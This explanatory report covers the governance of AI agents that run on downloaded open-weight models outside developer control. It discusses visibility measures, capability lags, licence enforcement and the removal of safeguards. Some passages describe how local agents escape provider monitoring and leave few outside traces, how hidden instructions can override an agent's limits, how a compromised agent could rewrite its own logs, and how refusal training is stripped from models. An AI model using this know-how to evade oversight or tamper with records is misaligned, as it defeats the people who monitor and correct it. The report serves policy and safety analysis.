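# Governing AI agents built on open-weight models and run outside developer control

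## What is an AI agent outside developer control?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, with little human direction. Most agents combine a language model, which selects the next action, with a program that carries it out. When a company runs both parts on its own servers, it can watch the agent and switch it off. However, some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and free software can turn such a model into an agent. If someone runs both on a private computer, the company that developed the model can neither observe nor stop the agent. Many rules and safety practices for AI rely on that company, so it is unclear what governs an agent the company cannot reach.

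### The parts of an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it acts directly on the world, pursues long-term goals and works out its own methods without human intervention. The paper uses "agent" only for systems with fairly high agency. A language model alone does not qualify, because it only takes in and produces text.

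A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, regardless of its licence terms. A hosted model runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model developer is the company or group that trained the model and published it or sells access to it.

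Whether a downloaded model fits on a private computer depends mostly on memory. In *Install a local-first AI agent*, the chipmaker NVIDIA recommends Qwen3.6 27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, for graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 54 gigabytes, far too much for a 24-gigabyte card. At 4 bits, it needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text it is working on. Rounding the weights to fewer bits is called quantisation. Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Local AI Governance* that weights can be reduced to as few as 3 bits, with some loss of performance.

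An agent framework is software that lets a model plan, remember and use tools in a loop. A tool is any function that the framework can run on the model's behalf, such as opening a file or operating a web browser. The model retains nothing between requests, so its memory is whatever the framework stores and feeds back to it later. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs a particular agent. European law has a narrower term, "deployer", which covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority except in personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist with an agent at home is an operator but not a deployer.

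The best-known open-source framework is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts. A gateway keeps connections open to chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack and routes each message to the right session. The runtime assembles the model's input and handles its reply, which a tool layer turns into actions on files, websites or devices. Operators can add skills, which are packages built around an instruction file, without changing the core program. Finally, OpenClaw stores its sessions, so past exchanges can affect what the agent does later.

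Several of these choices matter for governance. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined the source code in March 2026. At that time, the agent kept its memory in ordinary text files on the operator's disk, with a local search index. A timer woke the agent every 30 minutes by default, so it could act even when nobody had written to it. The operator described its character and limits in a file called SOUL.md, which the framework inserted into every request to the model. Those limits hold only as far as the model follows them, and a hostile instruction hidden in a web page or document can override them.

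The people who maintain the framework have little control over it either. Anyone may copy and modify OpenClaw under the MIT licence. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an installation contacts the non-profit foundation behind the project only to check for a new version, and the operator can turn that check off. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, is off by default, as is a requirement that a human approve commands before they run.

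### One task on a fully local agent

Suppose an operator depends on a small open-source library that misreads dates. She wants her agent to fix the bug and submit the change to the library's maintainers. She has downloaded Qwen3.6 27B and runs it on her own machine with a program such as LM Studio or Ollama. In the settings of OpenClaw, her agent framework, she has set the model's address to a loopback address, which always leads back to the same computer. The agent is fully local because the model and the framework both run on hardware she controls.

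OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps in order: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming of the output, and storage. The operator types her request into the control page on her computer. If she had sent it through WhatsApp, it would have crossed another company's network first. The runtime then assembles the context, which includes a standing prompt, the text of SOUL.md, the available skills and tools, and her request. It passes this context to the model, which is another program running on the same machine.

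The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The first call might run a shell command that downloads the library's code and searches it for the date function. OpenClaw checks that the arguments have the right form, runs the command, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. Over the next rounds, the model calls tools to read a file, change two lines and run the library's tests. One test fails, so OpenClaw adds the error message to the context, the model returns a different edit, and the loop continues until the tests pass. So far, the site that supplied the code is the only outside party with any trace of the work.

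The agent submits the change with one more command, which uploads it to the code-hosting site under the operator's saved login and opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers merge the change. The site can record the account, the time, the network address and the change, but not whether a model wrote the code, or which one, unless the agent or the operator adds a label. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, cites an interview with a software engineer who said that a local agent on a consumer device leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a human at the same machine.

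OpenClaw then saves the transcript. At the next timed wake-up, the agent can check for a reply from the maintainers and revise its change without a new request from the operator.

Alibaba, which developed Qwen, received nothing during the task, so it had no request to refuse. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that local models come without the safety filters that hosting companies run. The model may still decline some requests because of its training, but an operator who has the weights can change that behavior too. The only full record of the task is on the operator's disk, and it may be unreliable. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its logs in a writable folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries.

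### Four arrangements

An agent could do the same bug fix under other setups, and what outsiders can do differs a good deal from one setup to another. The table compares a company's own hosted agent, a hybrid agent (whose framework runs on the operator's machine while the model runs elsewhere), an open-weight model on rented cloud hardware, and a fully local agent.

| Arrangement | Who sees the requests to the model? | Who can keep logs? | Who can refuse a request? | Who can shut the agent down? |
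|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own hosted agent | The company | The company; the user keeps what the company displays | The company | The company; the user can usually end a task |
| Hybrid agent | The operator and the company hosting the model | The host, for requests and replies; the operator, for these and for every local action | The host | The operator; the host can cut off the model, which stops an agent that has no other |
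| Open-weight model on rented cloud hardware | The operator; the cloud company owns the machine but is not a party to the exchange | The operator, in full; the cloud company, for billing and use of resources | No outside company, request by request; the cloud company can decline the customer | The operator; the cloud company, by ending the rental |
| Fully local agent | The operator | The operator | No outside company | The operator |

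In every row, the websites and services an agent uses see the actions it directs at them and can log or reject those actions. The code-hosting site in the example could have rejected the pull request under any of the four arrangements.

The entries describe what a party can do, which is often more than it does in practice. Chan and colleagues point out that some cloud providers offered selected business customers language models without stored logs, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse. Some customers could also turn off the safety filters. A hosted agent can therefore be supervised, but it is not necessarily supervised closely.

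In the hybrid arrangement, the evidence of what an agent did is split between the company running the model and the user's machine. Bollinger and colleagues use the example of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that works directly on the user's files while the model runs on Anthropic's servers. If the operator had fixed her bug this way, Anthropic would have received the assembled context in each round, including portions of the code and the test results, and could have declined to continue at any round. It could not have independently seen what the commands did on her machine, because the record of local execution stays with the client. Observers of network traffic might also notice regular connections to the model's servers, but they could learn little from the volume alone because many legitimate programs make the same connections.

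An agent run on rented hardware is a middle case. The model developer is not involved, as with a fully local agent, but a cloud company still bills the user and physically holds the machine. For this reason, Sokhansanj argues that open models in data centres are easier to oversee than open models on personal computers. It is harder to establish how much a cloud company can tell about the work on its machines.

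A developer can still restrict an agent built on an open-source framework if the agent runs on the developer's hosted model. Many OpenClaw agents are hybrids of this kind. Anthropic's hosted Claude models had become the "engine of choice" for the open-source agent community, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their flat-rate allowance with OpenClaw. They had to pay by use instead, and some reported costs 10 to 50 times higher. The following month Anthropic restored support on paid plans but limited it to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

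Anthropic said its reason was computing capacity, and operators could still buy access at the full API price, so the episode is weak evidence about safety enforcement. It does show that a model's supplier can single out agents built on one outside framework and change their terms, even though it doesn't control the framework's code.

That hold depends on how the operator has configured the agent, and one line in a settings file can determine whether the agent is hybrid or fully local. One sample configuration in OpenClaw's documentation names a Claude model as the first choice and a model on the operator's machine as the first fallback. When the hosted service returns an error, the framework switches models for that turn. A suspended account would presumably produce such an error, and the agent would continue on the smaller local model, though perhaps less capably. An operator can also reverse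 the order, so that the hosted company receives requests only when the local model fails and sees only scattered pieces of a task.

Whether a company can see an agent's requests depends on whose machine runs the model, even when the model's weights are open. Companies other than the original developer host open-weight models and sell access to them, and OpenClaw can connect to these services as easily as to Claude. The host then sees the requests, though the original developer may not.

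### What provider-centred governance assumes

Provider-centred governance relies on the company supplying a model to monitor, restrict or stop its use. Sokhansanj writes that hosted models provide "clear points of control" through which the company can watch usage, enforce safety restrictions and set prices. He says much writing on AI policy assumes, often without saying so, that AI runs in data centres that regulators can find.

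A company that runs a model receives every input and produces every output, so it can inspect, record and label them. It also supplies the computation, which it can withhold.

Chan and colleagues built three measures on this basis. The first is the agent identifier, a label on an agent's actions showing that an agent is involved and sometimes which one. For a request to an online service, the label could be a short header sent with the message. The second is real-time monitoring, in which automated checks flag rule violations or unusually consequential actions as they occur. For example, the company could pause a large payment until the user confirms it. The third is activity logs, which preserve selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can later trace a harm to its cause.

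An identifier could help a regulator respond to a financial scam run by an AI agent. If members of the public reported the agent, the regulator might find an identifier on its transactions. The identifier would lead to an "agent card", a file of information about the agent and the parties behind it. The regulator could then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

The paper's main analysis covers agents that a company runs and serves to users. Chan and colleagues call that company the deployer, a term European law uses in a different sense. They accepted that such companies would not account for all agent activity, but expected them to account for a substantial share, because the most capable models were available only through them and because using a service is often more convenient than running a system oneself. The first reason was based on the models of 2024,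 and how far it still holds depends on how capable downloadable models have become.

A later section of the paper, on decentralised deployments, covers cases where this premise doesn't hold. Users may run downloadable agents on cloud machines or their own hardware. They may also assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which seems significant enough alone to justify oversight. A malicious actor could do either deliberately to avoid detection by the authorities. In the scam example, the regulator would then find either no identifier on the transactions or one written by the operator, and would have no company to ask to shut the agent down. Two years later, Bollinger and colleagues reached a similar view of fully local agents. They found no billing relationship and no third party able to see what the agent is doing, and judged that such agents leave almost no traces visible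 from outside.

Many operators run models locally because of this invisibility, and most of their motives are ordinary. Sokhansanj cites hospitals that must protect patient records and lawyers who risk losing legal privilege if a hosting company logs their prompts. Chan and colleagues were wary of restoring full visibility because the companies monitoring agents could gather sensitive information about much of society. They still proposed that cloud companies ask operators of large deployments for proof of visibility measures, and that online services require those measures for access. They also proposed voluntary standards and open-source tools to make identifiers easy to adopt, and suggested that compliance count when the law assigns liability to people who run their own agents.

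## How capable and how common are these agents?

Hosted models are still more capable than open-weight ones, as they were when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024. The best open-weight models trail by about three to seven months on most estimates and need far more memory than a home computer has. A fully local agent on ordinary hardware is further behind, perhaps by about a year. The number of people who run one is much less certain.

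### The lag behind hosted models

Researchers express the lag in months by finding the first day on which a proprietary model matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for a leading open-weight model, comparing it with publicly available proprietary models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that models that were given different tests can be placed on one scale.

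On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best hosted model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag at release shows no steady trend across earlier models. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the public is further behind than these figures show.

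Other general measures give similar results. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average of three months.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models on a measure that bears more directly on agents: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Using data from METR, an independent evaluator, Mozilla calculated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could. Mozilla put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and a model behind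 it by that ratio would manage about seven. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

Some estimates of the lag are longer for cybersecurity. In October 2026, the top open-weight model on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best closed models had scored at the same level six to seven months earlier.

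In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports two kinds of tests on GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the same model. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems suited to a data analyst to ones for specialists with ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best hosted models from four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then got no further.

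AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these exercises. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. A planning limit would matter for agents of every kind. The combined tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

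The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, while its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026. The difference between the three-month and seven-month lags above may therefore be due as much to the choice of tests, models and dates as to a particular weakness of open-weight models in cybersecurity.

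The estimated lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. If so, public benchmarks somewhat understate the lag.

Open-weight models can still do serious damage even if they lag by a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Its authors work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments support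 their finding. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

### What fits on a private computer

Few people could run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. The memory a model needs is its number of parameters (or weights) multiplied by the bytes each occupies, which is half a byte at 4 bits. A model with 35 billion parameters needs 17.5 gigabytes and still fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the software developer Simon Willison, so it needs 1,400 gigabytes, or 59 such cards.

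| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 24-gigabyte cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 117.5 GB | 5 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 59 |

These figures cover the weights alone. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at each step. Ergo, for example, uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. This makes the models faster but does not reduce the memory they need, because the next step may use different parameters. The boundary between home and data-centre hardware is not sharp, because some workstations have far more memory than a graphics card, and a determined operator can split a model across several machines and accept slower replies.

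Open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card also lag behind the best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes only one estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025. Epoch AI found then that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best hosted models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index in July 2025, about eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024.

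Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The comparison was also a limited guide to how well models work as agents. Two of its four measures were sets of exam-style questions and a third ranked chat answers by users' votes, and a model can do well on all three but still fail partway through a long task.

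Epoch AI's ECI scores from May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the 35-billion-parameter model in the table above, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. A much larger open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, had passed that level in July 2025 with a score of 145.8, and OpenAI's hosted model o3 had passed it in April 2025 with 147.3. The small model was therefore at least seven months behind large open-weight models and at least ten months behind hosted ones.

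This calculation uses a single small model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, and Epoch AI's confidence interval for its score runs from 141.0 to 151.4. The model would be only about three months behind the hosted frontier at the top of that range, but 13 months or more behind at the bottom. The score is also for a hosted version, and an operator who rounds the weights to 4 bits to fit them on a graphics card would probably get slightly worse results.

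AISI's network exercise is another reason to expect that small models' general scores overstate their ability as agents. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the 32-step exercise. If a model of that size has trouble sustaining such a long plan, one small enough to run on a gaming graphics card may well have more trouble. A better way to test this would be to run small models, quantized to 4 bits, through long agent tasks on the hardware that operators own.

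### Are local models too weak to matter?

A study by Bollinger and colleagues gives some support to the view that weak hardware limits the danger from fully local agents. The 14 practitioners they interviewed included AI security engineers and people who work on deploying frontier models. Of the ways to detect an AI system that had escaped human control, the interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the companies that run models. Bollinger and colleagues argue that every reasoning step of an agent with frontier capabilities must pass through a small number of cloud companies. If they are right, an agent that runs entirely on a home computer is hard to detect but well short of the frontier.

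The hardware figures support part of this argument. An operator with one graphics card cannot run a model like Kimi K3, so an agent using the strongest open-weight model will usually run in a data centre. But that data centre need not belong to one of a few large companies. Anyone who owns or rents enough servers can run a downloaded model, and AISI points out that copies can run on private systems that nobody monitors. The traffic that the interviewees wanted to watch would not exist if the agent and the model were on the same private network.

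The argument is also about the frontier, which keeps advancing, while the difficulty of a particular harmful task may stay much the same. An agent does not need the best model of December 2026 for a task that the best model of early 2025 could already do. According to Epoch AI's scores, a model that fits on one graphics card had come close to o3 by February 2026, before Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June.

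GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. If small models stay about seven months behind large open-weight ones, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card could match it around March 2027. This rough projection applies one comparison on general tests to a demanding specialist skill, and small models could take considerably longer to build attacks like those on Firefox. Still, only a much longer delay would justify ignoring local models. Bollinger and colleagues warn that the opportunity to detect agents from outside may be closing as agents move from the cloud to private machines.

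For everyday work, having a frontier model matters even less. Models a year behind the frontier can easily fix a date bug in a small library, as the agent in the earlier example did, and many operators will accept a weaker model for the sake of privacy.

### How many agents run this way?

Most of the evidence on numbers concerns OpenClaw, and the easiest figure to find is its count of stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) traced the count in *ASTELD* from the project's renaming on 29 January 2026. The project gained 60,000 stars in four days, passed 250,000 on 3 March to become the most-starred software project on the site, and exceeded 360,000 by late April. Growth picked up in March as interest surged in China, where traffic rose by 1,436% in a month. By late April more than 1,800 people had contributed to the project.

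A GitHub star is a bookmark that any account holder can add without installing the software, and a person who installs it on five machines may never add one. Comparisons with older projects can also mislead. Li and colleagues compare OpenClaw's growth with the 30 years that the Linux kernel took to gather its stars, but GitHub has existed only since 2008. The star counts show that OpenClaw attracted enormous attention in early 2026, but they are a poor guide to how many agents were running then and a worse one to how many are running in December.

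Another approach is to scan the internet for machines on which OpenClaw's gateway accepts outside connections. These counts can differ severalfold even if the number of agents stays the same. A one-day scan records the machines that answer that day, while a running total over several weeks may count one machine many times as its network address changes. A search for one name or one version of the control page will also miss some installations, because the software was called Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw within about two months, and Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives. Some researchers may count every address that gives a plausible response, while others count only those they have confirmed.

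Even a perfect scan would measure how many agents are exposed to the internet, not how many are in use. It would miss agents that accept connections only from their own computer and those behind an ordinary home router. Agents on rented servers would probably be overrepresented because those servers usually have public addresses. Careful operators who run everything locally for privacy are among the least likely to appear.

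Stars and scans don't show which model an agent uses, so they cannot separate fully local agents from hybrids. The project's history suggests that hybrids were the norm at first. Clawdbot ran on Anthropic's hosted Claude models, and the project began supporting a range of models only when it was renamed in January. Claude's popularity among OpenClaw users in April also suggests this. Since then, Anthropic has changed its prices and small models have improved. Both changes may have led some operators to switch to local models, but they don't show how many did.

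Figures on the use of open-weight models don't show how many agents run outside developer control, because much of that use takes place on companies' servers. Epoch AI's table, for example, includes versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 served by the hosting companies Fireworks and Together. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion for the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models, but that number covers agents of every kind, wherever they run.

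Several organisations have data that could improve estimates of how common these agents are. The foundation behind OpenClaw could count the installations that check for a new version. Model repositories can count downloads, but one download may be used on a hundred machines or none. Hosting companies can count the hybrid agents that call their models. Surveying a representative sample of operators would be the most direct way to measure the share of agents that run locally.

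## What control does a developer keep after publishing a model's weights?

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, close an account, correct a fault for every user or withdraw the model. After publishing the weights, it can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. Its remaining controls are the licence, which it may not be able to enforce, and the refusals it trained into the model, which other people can remove. A developer therefore has the most influence before release, when it decides what to publish and when.

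### Permissive and restrictive licences

A licence sets out what other people may do with a model. Two of the most common, Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from open-source software. Both let users run, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, mainly on the condition that they keep the copyright notice and pass on the licence text. Apache 2.0 also makes these rights irrevocable, so a developer cannot withdraw them from someone who turns out to be running a harmful agent.

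A developer can write an acceptable use policy, which lists things that users must not do with the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such a policy conflicts with a permissive licence. Apache 2.0, for example, places no limits on use and lists every condition on redistribution, which leaves no room for further prohibitions. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that forbid use in a particular field.

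Meta avoids the conflict by making its policy part of a custom licence for its Llama models. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) also contain restrictions on use. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for them amid growing concern about deepfakes and mass-produced fake news. The research project BigScience wrote one for its language model BLOOM. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a similar licence that forbids, among other things, harassing people and spreading verifiably false information to harm them. Anyone who passes on a model under a RAIL licence must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

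Most of the popular models have no such restrictions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main repository for model weights, in January 2026. Of these, 307 had a permissive licence and only 106 came with an acceptable use policy. For 89 of those 106 models, the policy was part of a custom licence. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

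Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues found no reference to the policy in the licence or the model cards, which are the documentation pages that accompany models on a repository. An operator like the one who fixed the date bug could download a Qwen model, read everything that came with it and never learn that the policy exists.

### Who could enforce a breach?

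Suppose an operator uses a Llama model to run an agent that defrauds people, which Meta's policy forbids. Because Meta granted the licence, it could sue for damages or for an injunction, which is a court order to stop. But it would first have to discover the fraud and identify the operator, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers often have no practical way to detect what people do with downloaded models. Even if Meta identified the operator and had clear evidence, it might lose, because it is uncertain which of Meta's legal rights the operator has violated.

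A licence usually rests on copyright, because copying a protected work without permission is unlawful. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights, because a court could regard them as purely functional. Chae and colleagues add that copyright requires a human author. Courts have not settled the question, but if Henderson and Lemley are right, a user who ignores the licence does not infringe copyright.

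Meta could argue instead that the operator broke a contract. A contract needs agreement, and US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website links to without drawing the user's attention to them. A developer is in a stronger position if it makes people accept the terms before they can download the model, as Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* suggests. Even then, the contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and an operator who gets a modified copy from a stranger's account has made no agreement with Meta. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law allows people to copy. Henderson and Lemley found that federal laws on copy protection and computer misuse offer little help as alternatives.

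As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms. Developers had only suspended accounts, which works against users of a hosted service. They had opportunities to sue, because licences for open image generators almost universally prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented, and many users made such images anyway. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images, but the complaint relied on California's unfair competition law, not on a licence.

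More recent evidence is limited but consistent with this. One interviewee in the study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that courts had still not rigorously tested RAIL licences and that the licences could give developers a "false sense of security".

Some laws nevertheless rely on licences. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the model's ability to label its output. The licensee must then stop using the model. Revoking the licence does not disable a downloaded model, so ending its use depends on the licensee's cooperation or on a lawsuit.

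Restrictions also become harder to trace as people modify models and republish them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited more than 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face. They found that evidence of the original restrictions halved every 1.31 derivation steps, where each step is a new model built from an existing one. At that rate, about 20% of the evidence survives three steps. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of models had too little public information to determine which restrictions applied. A restriction may still have legal force after its text has disappeared, but the developer would struggle to show that a later user knew about it.

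Chae and colleagues would repair the licence by rewriting Apache 2.0 to refer to models and their outputs and attaching an acceptable use policy. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy, but it would not settle whether copyright covers weights or help Meta find an operator. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical, but they think a clear policy can still shape what users expect of one another and give repositories a reason to act against a model. Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, because companies could use them to obstruct research and competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

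### Monitoring, suspension and recall

A company can withdraw a hosted model completely if it has not published the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had not published the models' weights, so users could not run them independently, and an operator whose hybrid agent depended on one of them would have had to switch to another model for 19 days.

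If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped it from offering further downloads, but agents already running on downloaded copies would have kept running. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model or ensure that they all receive safety updates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot reverse an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

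A developer cannot in practice recall a widely downloaded model, because too many copies are in circulation. By September 2025, Hugging Face had recorded 38.4 million downloads of one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many were probably repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems, but even a small fraction of that total would leave copies on far more machines than Alibaba could trace.

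People also republish models in other forms. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of them, mostly from a few accounts that specialise in converting models to run on ordinary hardware. The copies remain available when the original disappears because they are spread across different accounts, file formats and sites. The figures are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories, and they cover only public repositories, not copies on private disks.

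When a company fixes a fault in a hosted model, every user gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each operator decides whether to install it. An operator may have a good reason to keep the old version, for example because her agent works reliably with it.

A fully local agent needs no account that the developer could suspend, and it sends the developer no record of its work. Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer can still learn about misuse indirectly, by looking for patterns of abuse on hosted models and assuming that similar things happen on local ones, or by examining the modified versions that people publish. It can also build a hidden signal into a model so that investigators can recognise copies or trace text back to it. These signals are harder to preserve in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because users can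 alter the weights or the software that runs them. A surviving signal would show which model an agent used, but not who was running the agent.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Training to refuse harmful requests is the only safeguard on a hosted model that is part of the weights. A developer can also publish a guard model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs, but the operator can leave it out. Tse and colleagues still recommend guard models because they reduce accidents and deter people with little skill or determination.

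Refusal training is a much weaker safeguard in a model that anyone can modify. Engineers routinely fine-tune published models (train them further on new examples), and people can use this and other methods to remove refusals. For the 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories under 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

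Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts about subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulation. On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified models with 80.0%. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied, and Sokhansanj agreed with its judgment on 99.7% of the 300 replies he checked.

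The two percentages come from 25 models, not from all 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj chose the 20 modified models to represent the main model families, with a preference for large and recent ones, so they are not a random sample. One of the five unmodified models also raised the baseline considerably by complying with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but the difference between the groups is too large for them to explain.

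Model size made no consistent difference. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as others with 70 billion. A 14-billion-weight model needs only 7 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, so an operator can run one on a fairly modest graphics card.

The test is weaker evidence about agents, because the models wrote only a single answer to each prompt. An agent that carries out a fraud has to complete many steps, and removing safeguards could make a model worse at long tasks. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, which suggests the damage to their general abilities was small. A direct test would compare modified and unmodified versions of the same models on long, harmless tasks.

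*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's willingness to help separately from its knowledge. Original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. But removing the safeguards made no significant difference to scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of potentially hazardous biological knowledge. Those scores rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Refusal training had left the knowledge in place, so the more capable a model is, the more dangerous it becomes when its refusals are removed.

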